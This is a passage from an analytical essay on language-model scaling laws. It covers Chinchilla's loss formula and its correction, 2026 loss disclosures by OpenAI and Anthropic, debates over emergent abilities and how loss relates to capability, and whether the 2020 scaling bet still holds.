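Hoffmann's team combined size and data in one formula:

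L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is again the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure which name follows "my sister is called". The second term is the penalty for a limited number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on a limited amount of text. Both penalties shrink towards zero as N and D grow, but E stays the same.

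The paper gives E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Chinchilla, the model the team built to test their conclusions, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Seventy billion to the power 0.34 is about 4,870, so the size penalty is 406.4/4,870, or 0.083. The same steps give a data penalty of 0.163, and adding both penalties to E gives a loss of about 1.94.

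Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so ten times the parameters and ten times the text need about 100 times the computation. The loss then falls only to about 1.81, but in this fit 1.69 of that cannot be removed by scaling. The two penalties that make up the rest fall by half, from a total of 0.247 to 0.124.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla | Ten times Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion | 700 billion |
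| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Size penalty | 0.052 | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| Data penalty | 0.251 | 0.163 | 0.086 |
| Loss, with E = 1.69 | 1.99 | 1.94 | 1.81 |
| Loss, corrected fit | 2.00 | 1.97 | 1.89 |

The last row is a correction from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), an attempt to reproduce the formula. Besiroglu and colleagues didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 training runs from a published graph, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. The printed coefficients fitted these runs badly, for two reasons. The original paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical run. The program searching for the best coefficients had also stopped too early, as the original team later confirmed. The early stop also made the error bars so narrow that about 600,000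 training runs would have been needed to justify them.

The corrected formula is

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Correcting the formula strengthens the practical advice. The original formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which disagreed with the team's two other methods and with the 20 they used for Chinchilla. The corrected formula gives about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the advice holds up.

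Forecasts for much larger models are less certain. The original fit predicts a loss of 1.81 for the model ten times Chinchilla's size. This is just below the new value of E, so on the corrected fit no amount of computation would reach it. The new E has a standard error of 0.03, however, so the two fits don't clearly contradict each other here. Researchers infer E from how the curve bends, and small changes in the fit can move it by as much as the entire reduction in loss expected from 100 times more computation.

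### Predictions made in advance

A formula with five adjustable numbers can fit old results without being much use for predicting new ones. Chinchilla was a real test because its developers predicted, before training it, that a model a quarter of Gopher's size, trained on over four times the text with the same amount of computation, would perform better. In their experiments that fixed the computation and varied the model size, the largest budget was about 1/200 of Gopher's. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tasks, and it scored 67.5% on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, more than seven points above Gopher.

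OpenAI tested a forecast over a wider gap. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting a curve of the form L = aC^b + c, where C is computation and c corresponds to E, to small models trained in the same way as GPT-4. Each used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run, and it was very close to the final loss on code from OpenAI's own codebase. However, OpenAI announced the forecast and the result together, so outsiders have to trust its account of which came first, and companies have little reason to publish forecasts that fail.

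Forecasts from scaling laws get worse the further they go beyond the data used to fit them. *Skaling* (2026) compares several formulas on collections of existing training runs. In one collection, Hoffmann's formula accounts for 99.5% of the variation in loss, yet its error on the most distant runs is about three times its error within the range used for fitting. In another, the ratio is about six. That is acceptable for a developer planning the next model, but forecasts of the loss after another million-fold increase in computation are much less reliable.

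Developers still rely on these forecasts. Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and now its chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

### OpenAI's figures and the supposed plateau

Companies rarely publish their models' losses, but OpenAI's chief scientist did so in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki wanted developers to use loss as a shared yardstick for safety limits. On code from OpenAI's codebase that the models had not trained on, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the newest models below 0.8.

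These numbers cannot be compared with Chinchilla's 1.94, because code is more predictable than ordinary prose and the models use different tokens. A loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.37 on average (a geometric mean). This average was 0.40 for GPT-4 and is over 0.45 for the newest models.

The improvement was very uneven. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the 13 models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to loss against release date, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster.

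The chart gives some support to people who said in 2024 and 2025 that pretraining had plateaued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, to later stages of training and to models that reason before they answer. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the same chart as evidence against a plateau, because the loss has since fallen a long way.

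The disagreement comes partly from what is on the horizontal axis. Scaling laws relate loss to computation, and OpenAI's chart relates it to dates. Suppose that

L = E + k / C^γ

where k and γ are constants and C is the computation used for the best model so far. The rate at which loss changes over time is then

dL/dt = −γ × (L − E) × g

where g is the growth rate of C. If the company stops increasing computation, g is zero and the loss stays flat. If it then scales up quickly, the loss drops. For the loss to fall seven times faster, computation has to double a little more than seven times as often, say every three months instead of every two years. Every model could lie exactly on the same smooth curve in computation while the chart by date shows a long plateau and then a cliff.

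A company can also make better use of each operation, which has much the same effect as using more operations. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the best public methods and text from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over those years, better text improved the models as much as using 12 times the computation would have, and better model designs and training methods improved them as much as using 3.7 times the computation. They had to compare the models on fairly easy test questions, since loss isn't a fair comparison when the training text differs. Their models also used less than a fifty-thousandth of Chinchilla's computation, so the gains for a leading model could be quite different. Still, such gains could explain why loss may fall even when computation doesn't increase, and why it may fall suddenly when several improvements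 go into one run.

This could be what happened at OpenAI. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of saved-up research and computing power almost at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described the model at the bend in METR's graph as the result of two years of research coming together. If gw is right, the steep fall is partly catching up and won't necessarily continue. Mowshowitz thinks the figures should make people more confident that progress is accelerating.

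The measurements may also exaggerate the bend. OpenAI acknowledges that it had only a small amount of held-out text, and the philosopher Toby Ord has worried that the shape of the curve is an artifact. A change of tokenizer could produce such an artifact. If a model gives "violence" a probability of 0.25, the loss on the word is 1.39 as a single token. If the tokenizer splits the word in two, the total loss can stay the same, but the average falls to 0.69 per token. OpenAI moved to a larger vocabulary with GPT-4o, and larger vocabularies tend to have longer tokens, which raise the average. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the flat stretch may hide some real progress. The choice of test also matters, because putting more code in the training text would lower the loss on code without necessarily helping elsewhere.

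A "plateau" can therefore mean that loss stopped falling because a company stopped adding resources, or that it stopped falling even though the company kept adding them. Only the second would count against the scaling law. OpenAI's figures show that pretraining improved again after the flat years, but not whether the law has held since GPT-4, because OpenAI didn't publish how much computation went into each model. Raschka would also like to see the same plot with computation on the axis, which would show whether OpenAI's recent models lie on, below, or above the old curve.

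(Anthropic has since published its own curve of pretraining loss, which also falls over time. Kaplan released it on 4 December 2026 in response to Pachocki's.)

### Are the exponents a wall?

A sceptic can accept all these measurements and see them as a reason to doubt scaling. Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, argue that the exponents are too small for scaling to make language models reliable enough for science. Both work on computer simulation, where researchers routinely ask how much more computation it takes to reduce an error.

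If error falls as 1/C^α, where C is the resources used, halving it takes 2^(1/α) times the resources. The Monte Carlo method, which estimates a quantity by random sampling, has an exponent of 0.5, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. Coveney and Succi use 0.1 for language models, which is generous because the exponents from 2020 are lower. At 0.1, halving the error takes about 1,000 times the resources. At 0.05, the 2020 exponent for computation, it takes about a million times as much computation, and cutting the error to a tenth would take 10²⁰ times as much, which is infeasible.

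They acknowledge that an exponent of 0.1 is far better than any practical grid method could manage on text. Methods that divide a problem into a grid become hopeless when there are many variables, and a text of 100 ten-letter words has about 1,000. But they think 0.1 is still too low in absolute terms. They suggest this is because the features that let these networks learn so much also produce frequent large errors, which extra data is slow to remove. This explanation is more speculative than the arithmetic.

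The arithmetic depends heavily on treating the whole loss as error. The formula from 2020 has no E, so the natural unpredictability of text counts as something that the model has failed to learn. With Hoffmann's formula, we can ask instead how fast the removable part shrinks. If a developer divides computation between size and data in the best way, the two penalties together fall as 1/C^γ, with

γ = αβ/(α + β)

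This exponent is 0.15 with the original coefficients and 0.18 with the corrected ones. Halving the removable loss then takes about 90 or 50 times the computation, respectively, rather than a million. Those factors are large, but developers have managed increases of that size before. Cutting the removable loss to a tenth would still take roughly 400,000 to 3 million times the computation, so returns diminish steeply on any of these fits. The more favourable exponents also depend on E, which is the least certain number in the formula.

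Coveney and Succi concede that loss isn't a true measure of error. A slightly wrong guess about the next word often does no harm, and a model with zero loss would not be desirable. How much a given drop in loss improves a model's abilities is a separate question, and their conclusion about scientific reliability depends on the answer.

Their main example of diminishing returns was GPT-4.5, which cost users 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o and was better at writing but not substantially better at mathematics or science. They explicitly left out models trained to reason before answering, which now looks like a serious omission because a later OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. gw infers that the model was either GPT-6.2 Astra or one sharing its pretraining. So the small exponents mean that gaining ability from pretraining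 alone takes a lot of compute, but they haven't prevented systems built on pretraining from doing serious mathematics.

### Whether earlier bets had a curve

Lenat and Feigenbaum's 1987 curve had no units, so nobody could have checked it, whereas the people scaling language models had measured their returns. Cyc's builders also expected better returns. Their curve rose more and more steeply up to competence, while each doubling of a language model's resources reduces loss by less than the one before.

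Cyc's staff expected the number of new common-sense entries needed per encyclopedia article to fall from dozens to about 0.1. They could have tested this by recording how many articles they had finished and how many new entries each one needed. A drop of more than two hundredfold would have been obvious within the first few years, even with sloppy counting. But the figures Lenat published in 1995 were totals. His million axioms, spread over the planned 30,000 articles, come to about 33 per article. Axioms and entries are different units, so this only hints that the number had not fallen to 0.1.

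Computer chess had a scaling curve decades before language models did. In *Computer Chess Strength* (1982), Ken Thompson of Bell Labs played versions of his program Belle against each other, identical except for how far ahead they looked. Looking one half-move further added roughly 200 rating points, with smaller gains at greater depths. Each extra half-move multiplies the number of positions to examine, so playing strength rose with the logarithm of computing power. People could extend this trend towards the world champion's rating, and Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997.

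In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three of AI's founders, wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour, but following the curve produced only stronger chess programs.

At least one earlier method therefore had a measured curve, though expert systems and Cyc seem not to have had one linking the resource to performance. Having such a curve also doesn't meet the test for a difference in kind, because it helps people notice a stall but doesn't remove the cause. If Cyc's builders had kept a perfect record of entries per article, they would still have had to write the entries by hand, and would only have found out sooner that the work was not getting easier. For language models, the curves are good evidence that loss keeps falling as developers add resources, over a very wide range. But the chess programs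 also kept improving on their own measure, so proponents also need to argue that predicting text is a better route to general ability than winning at chess was.

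## Whether lower prediction error means greater ability

The scaling bet can succeed only if lower prediction error brings wider ability, which higher ratings never brought to chess programs. Proponents argue that predicting text should be different, and researchers have collected a fair amount of data on whether it is.

### From prediction to understanding

The argument usually starts with compression. Pachocki writes that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. A compressor is equivalent to a predictor. If a sender and a receiver have the same language model, the sender can encode each token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave that token. A token with a probability of 0.25 takes 2 bits, and one with a probability of 0.01 takes 6.6. Chinchilla's loss of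 1.94 is equivalent to 2.8 bits per token, whereas numbering the tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 15.6 bits per token. Any fall in loss makes the compressed file smaller.

Compressing data well might require understanding it. For example, a file that lists the product of every pair of three-digit numbers has 810,000 lines. Using the fact that some digits are more common than others shrinks it a little. A program that can multiply regenerates the whole file from a few lines of code, and it also gives the right answer for numbers that aren't in the file. Proponents think the same is true of ordinary text on a much larger scale, because text contains the results of calculations, the moves of chess games and the diagnoses at the end of case reports, and a model can predict those tokens well only if it can do something like the work that produced them. The web notes *GPT 4.5* quote a speaker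 in an OpenAI discussion: "Lower test loss means greater intelligence in all these intangible, amazing, mysterious ways."

The argument works for a perfect predictor. If nobody can predict certain text without multiplying, then a model that predicts all text as well as possible can multiply. The argument's weak premise is that a model with a somewhat lower loss must have somewhat more of the ability. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens take little thought to predict. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the result of a calculation, and a model raises the probability it gives these tokens from 0.01 to 0.99. It has learned arithmetic, and its loss has fallen by 0.00046. If a tenth of all tokens are punctuation marks, the model could get the same reduction by raising the probability it typically gives them from 0.500 to 0.502.

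A model can also be capable without predicting well. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, yet it could be arbitrarily capable. The best predictor of human writing also reproduces human mistakes wherever people usually make them, which is undesirable in a general intelligence.

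The link between loss and ability has to come from measurement. The best evidence for it is that models with the same loss tend to do about equally well on tasks, even if they differ in size and in how much text they were trained on. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) collect this result from several earlier studies in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. It suggests that loss reflects something general about a model, and not just how its developers spent their budget.

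### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing tests

Loss falls smoothly as models grow, but scores on tasks often don't rise smoothly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a test of two- and three-digit arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until the score jumped at 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much computation did far better.

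One of their cases bears directly on how to judge a scaling bet. A test called Word in Context asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters. Its makers suspected its design or its training objective, and suggested building a different type of model that reads text in both directions. Google then got above chance with PaLM, a model of the same general type as GPT-3 with 540 billion parameters. Anyone who had taken GPT-3's failure for a limit of the method would have been wrong. (The example is a favourable one. Wei and colleagues also counted dozens of tasks on which the largest models of 2022 were still at chance.)

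A model's test score can jump even if the model improves gradually. Suppose a test asks for sums with ten-digit answers, each digit is one token, and an answer counts only if all ten digits are right. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in computation halves the loss on each digit, and that errors on different digits are independent. The probability of getting one digit right is e^(−loss), so the probability of getting all ten right is e^(−10 × loss).

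| Computation | Loss per digit | One digit right | Wrong digits per answer | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 8.0 | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 3.3 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.5 | 61% |

On a 100-question test, the first two models would almost certainly get none right and the third would get about two. A graph of the scores would look flat and then climb steeply, although the loss halved at every step.

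Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that most reported emergence is of this kind. They tested GPT-3 models of several sizes on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the all-or-nothing scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also reviewed the abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% of these appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives full marks if the correct option has the highest probability and no marks otherwise. They also made abilities appear to emerge suddenly in image-processing networks by choosing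 a suitable way to score them.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss on the right answers was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. They considered this explanation incomplete, partly because it could not predict the scale at which a score would start to rise sharply. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues objected more directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They rescored MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice test, using the probability that a model gave to the correct answer and then the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. Neither measure has a cut-off, but both still improved only once pretraining loss had dropped below a certain level, so some tipping points remain even when the scoring changes.

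Even where the mirage explanation is right, the jump matters to anyone who needs the correct sum, because an answer with nine of its ten digits right is still wrong. A score stuck at zero is poor evidence that a method has stalled, since the model may be improving in a way the test doesn't measure. But developers can't tell from a smooth loss curve when a model will gain a particular ability.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, associates a loss of about 0.76 on OpenAI's own code with the first groundbreaking results in mathematics, and expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. The mathematics results had already happened when he made this association. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's response that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear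 at which loss.

### Forecasting a particular task

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five families of models and twelve tests in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* and found another reason multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast. A researcher has to forecast the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the correct one, and the usual scaling laws don't cover the wrong options. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.10 to 0.20, so that its loss on that answer falls from 2.3 to 1.6, as a scaling law would predict. If the probability of one wrong option also rises from 0.05 to 0.25, the larger model gets the question wrong where the smaller one got it right.

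The effect is large. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90% of the questions. When the correct answer was compared with the other options, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high, and marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relationship further. Using the Brier score did not restore the correlation. This qualifies the 2023 paper, because a scoring rule without a cut-off may remove a sudden jump and still leave the result hard to predict.

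Lourie and colleagues tested how often task scores can be forecast from loss. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study whose researchers had reported orderly scaling, and found a close fit to the standard formula on only 18, or 39%. On the other 28, as models improved at prediction, scores fell, rose and then fell, varied erratically, showed no trend, or stayed flat before rising sharply.

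The 39% needs careful interpretation because a task where scores suddenly rise counts as a forecasting failure, even though the models did learn to do it. The figure also comes from a single set of experiments, and Lourie and colleagues allow that better methods may make such forecasts more reliable. According to the original study, individual tasks are hard to predict, and averages over dozens of tests show clearer trends. A developer can therefore have decent reason to expect the next model to be better overall while knowing little about which tasks it will be better at.

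Lourie and colleagues also found that the answer can depend on which held-back text researchers use. They compared models trained on two large collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, using a test of questions asked in conversation. One collection seemed to give more ability for the same loss when they measured loss on web text, but the other did when they measured it on computer code. A model's loss varies with the text it is tested on, and the argument from compression doesn't establish which text to use when treating loss as a measure of intelligence.

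### Equal loss, unequal scores

Developers now train models far more after pretraining, and this has weakened the link between prediction error and ability much further. Kaplan showed by how much in December 2026, by comparing the losses of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with their scores on a capability index. Anthropic adapted the index from one by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch's original combines nearly 40 tests, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The statistical method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), places models and tests on a single scale, so that success on a harder test counts as evidence of greater ability. Anthropic added many tests, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

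The values below are from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's charts. The two companies measure loss on different text, so loss can be compared only between models from the same company. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering.

| Model | Company | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
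| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |

The three Claude models have the same loss to three decimal places, but the last scores 10.5 points higher than the first. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound."

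This is partly a matter of definition, because developers measure pretraining loss before the reinforcement learning stage, so it can't reflect what a model gains in that stage. The table therefore doesn't show that better prediction is useless. GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o are a fairer comparison because both lack o1's training in long reasoning, and the one with the lower loss scores 10 points higher. But o1 gained 15.5 points over GPT-4o, and o3 gained 22, with almost no change in loss.

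The index also has weaknesses. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, although GPT-4.5 is about four points ahead in the table. An average over many tests can hide a weakness in the skill customers most want. Equal gains in points also need not be equal gains in ability. 机器之心 reports METR's finding that the rise in OpenAI's capability scores did not speed up in 2026 as much as the fall in its loss did. This could mean that a given drop in loss now brings less ability, or that a point near the top of the scale represents a bigger gain than a point lower down.

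Loss and later training have usually improved together, which makes it hard to tell their effects apart. Between Anthropic's Fable 5 and its strongest internal model of November 2026, loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225 and the index rose from 169.9 to 186.3, and both kinds of progress presumably contributed. Ivanov tried to separate them using 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted the equation

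index = a + b × (log-perplexity) + c × (release date)

where c is the number of points gained per year by models that are equally good at prediction. It came out at 6.9. The best open models, whose prediction also improved, were gaining about 13.3 points a year. Dividing one by the other gives 52%, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. So if developers of open models had stopped getting better at prediction, and everything else had gone on as before, their models would have kept improving about half as fast.

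Ivanov adjusted for differences between tokenizers, used only text more recent than any model's training data, and got much the same result on code, web pages and a mixture of other text. But 19 models is a small sample, and c includes the effect of everything besides prediction that improved over time. That covers better reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and possibly practice on the kinds of questions that appear in the tests. He is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading closed models.

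Even so, loss is a much better measure of progress than Cyc's count of assertions, because models with lower loss have usually been better at many other things. But loss measures only part of the goal, and Ivanov estimates that perhaps half of recent progress has come from something other than lower loss. A scaling law could therefore hold perfectly without language models reaching general intelligence. The models could also keep improving if the law failed, as the gains from GPT-4o to o3 suggest.

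## Whether the present bet is still the one made in 2020

Since late 2024, developers have got much of their progress from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which few people had in mind when they talked about scaling in 2020. A sceptic can say that the original bet failed and that its backers have moved their money to another one. A proponent can answer that they always bet on learning with more computation, and that pretraining was just the first way of doing it. The two sides are often talking about different claims, because "scaling" has at least three readings:

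- On the narrow reading, pretraining ever larger models on more text is enough to reach general intelligence.
- On the middle reading, learning methods that can absorb ever more computation are enough. Pretraining is one of them, and reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are others.
- On the wide reading, the present research programme will succeed with whatever it turns out to need, including techniques that nobody has invented yet.

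The narrow reading is the riskiest because it fails if bigger pretrained models stop getting closer to general intelligence. The middle reading fails if general intelligence needs something that computation and learning don't provide. It is hard to see what would refute the wide reading while researchers still have money. The wide reading also isn't really a scaling bet, because it doesn't specify a method or a resource, so the comparison with Cyc applies mainly to the other two.

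### What Branwen claimed

The best-known early statement of the bet is *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay that the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen published soon after GPT-3 appeared. The essay's "strong scaling hypothesis" is that once researchers have a network design they can apply almost uniformly, they can "simply train ever larger" networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge by itself.

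That sounds like the narrow reading, and part of the essay defends something close to it. People can predict English text with an error of about 0.7 bits per character, and Branwen estimated that language models were more than 0.4 bits worse. The models had already learned spelling and most grammar, so closing the gap would require harder skills, such as remembering whether a character in a story is dead, or knowing that ice cream in a freezer won't melt. A model that closed the gap could do any job that consists of writing. Branwen thought this logic was impeccable but didn't find it convincing until GPT-3, because closing the gap might have taken more text than exists, or the models might have gone on absorbing surface facts without learning to reason.

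But Branwen's forecast covered more than text prediction. The essay describes GPT as "not the whole picture, but a big part" of general intelligence. Branwen imagined a model 100 times larger, trained on 100 times the data, including video, photographs and robotics, as the backbone of a reinforcement learning agent that learned and planned across thousands of tasks, such as coding. In October 2025 Branwen added the note "Roughly, yes" to the forecast. Branwen also described OpenAI's own bet as simple reinforcement learning algorithms running on top of large, simple networks.

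The essay therefore supports the middle reading. Branwen described combining pretraining with reinforcement learning four years before o1, so proponents accused of moving the bet when they cite this combination did not invent it to cover a failure.

Branwen contrasted this with a "weak scaling hypothesis", and attributed the weak version to DeepMind. On that view, researchers would have to find the right algorithms one by one, in effect rebuilding a mammal's brain module by module, and could then scale up each module. Branwen guessed that this would take another decade or two. The weak hypothesis is closer to the wide reading but more definite, since it specifies what researchers have to find.

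### How the narrow reading lost support

The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason before answering. This gap may overstate the effect of reasoning, because developers also moved their effort to reasoning models, and the other models might have improved faster with more attention. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, a few months before any reasoning model was on sale, so it says only that the acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models.

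Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who worked on GPT-3, gave an influential account of the change in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, published in November 2025. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said that the field was returning to research, "just with big computers." He said pretraining had appealed to companies as a low-risk investment because they knew they would get something from adding data and computation, but that the data is finite. He agreed that 100 times more scale would make models different, but did not believe it would transform everything.

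Patel asked Sutskever what developers were scaling now. Sutskever said they had gone from scaling pretraining to scaling reinforcement learning, and that, going by what people were saying online, they now spent more computation on the latter. He was reluctant to call this scaling. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before anyone grades the result, so it learns little from a great deal of computation. A "value function", which estimates partway through whether an attempt is going well, would help. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows something went wrong before the game ends. Sutskever thought developers could achieve the same things without a value function, only more slowly. If a new technique gets more out of the same chips, he said, it becomes unclear whether a company is scaling or just using its resources better.

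His deeper complaint was that models generalise far worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Another student practises for only 100 hours and also does very well, and most people would expect that student to have the better career. Developers have to choose the tasks for reinforcement learning, and he suspected that they take ideas from the tests they want their models to do well on. That would explain why models do so well on hard tests but, when asked to fix a bug, bring back one they had already fixed.

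Sutskever was well placed to judge, but he also had an interest in the answer. His company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion, much less than its largest rivals, so it could compete only if ideas mattered more than having the biggest computers. The Decoder (2025) reported that he later clarified that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements, but "something important" would still be missing. He therefore rejected the narrow reading and doubted the middle one in its present form. He wanted a better learning method, which a supporter of the middle reading could adopt.

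Many other researchers had doubts too. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed its community for a March 2025 report on the future of the field, and 76% of those who answered the question said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield artificial general intelligence (AAAI, 2025).

The question covered all current approaches to AI, though people often cite the result as a verdict on language models. By early 2025 these approaches included reinforcement learning and reasoning models, so the answers count against the middle reading as well as the narrow one. They are not evidence for or against the wide reading, since someone who expects general intelligence to need one more invention would also answer "unlikely". The sample was also mostly academic. Of the 475 respondents, about 20% were students, and 67% gave a university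 as their main affiliation, compared with 19% in corporate research. Respondents could choose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% took the questions on reasoning, and 31% took those on AI with a physical body. If the questions on general intelligence drew a similar share, the 76% figure is based on answers from between 150 and 260 people.

In December 2025, Marcus declared victory in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*. He recalled having said since 2022 that scaling language models would never produce general intelligence, because more data would not fix their trouble with facts, reasoning and unusual cases, and he wrote that it hadn't. His evidence was mostly that prominent researchers at NeurIPS, the field's biggest conference, had come to agree with him, and that many companies were getting little return from the technology. This is good evidence that opinion has changed but weaker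 evidence that the method has stopped working, since a company can abandon pure pretraining because reinforcement learning has become a cheaper way to get the next improvement, even if pretraining still works.

### Pretraining in 2026

Pretraining still worked after the flat years. OpenAI's loss fell steeply in 2026, and 机器之心 reports that loss also dropped considerably in Anthropic's internal model of November.

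These gains support the narrow reading less than they appear to, because that reading is a bet on more of the same, and the developers seem to have changed their methods. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki wrote that a similar "avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" could conceivably come as soon as 2027, wording that suggests research results and not just larger chip orders. Anthropic has been more specific. Its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said in December 2026 that people overestimate how much computation its models need. According to 机器之心, most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer.

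Chinchilla took about 6 × 10²³ operations in 2022, so those Claude models used at most about 170 times as much. Under the corrected version of Hoffmann's formula, using 100 times Chinchilla's computation lowers the loss only from 1.97 to 1.89. That drop seems unlikely to explain the whole difference between a model that scored 67.5% on MMLU and one that works as a software engineer. Better data, better designs and later training must explain much of it.

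Developers also treat reinforcement learning as a partial substitute for pretraining. Kaplan's objections to a shared limit on loss, as summarised in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), include the worry that it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. This worry makes sense only if reinforcement learning could keep making models more capable without improving their predictions. On the narrow reading, it could not make them much more capable without that improvement.

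### Are current systems hybrids?

Marcus also argues that the bet changed because today's best systems have become neurosymbolic by using tools. Neurosymbolic AI, which he has long favoured, combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. A model asked to multiply two 40-digit numbers, for example, can write a one-line program and have an ordinary interpreter run it. The interpreter manipulates symbols by exact rules, as MYCIN and Cyc did.

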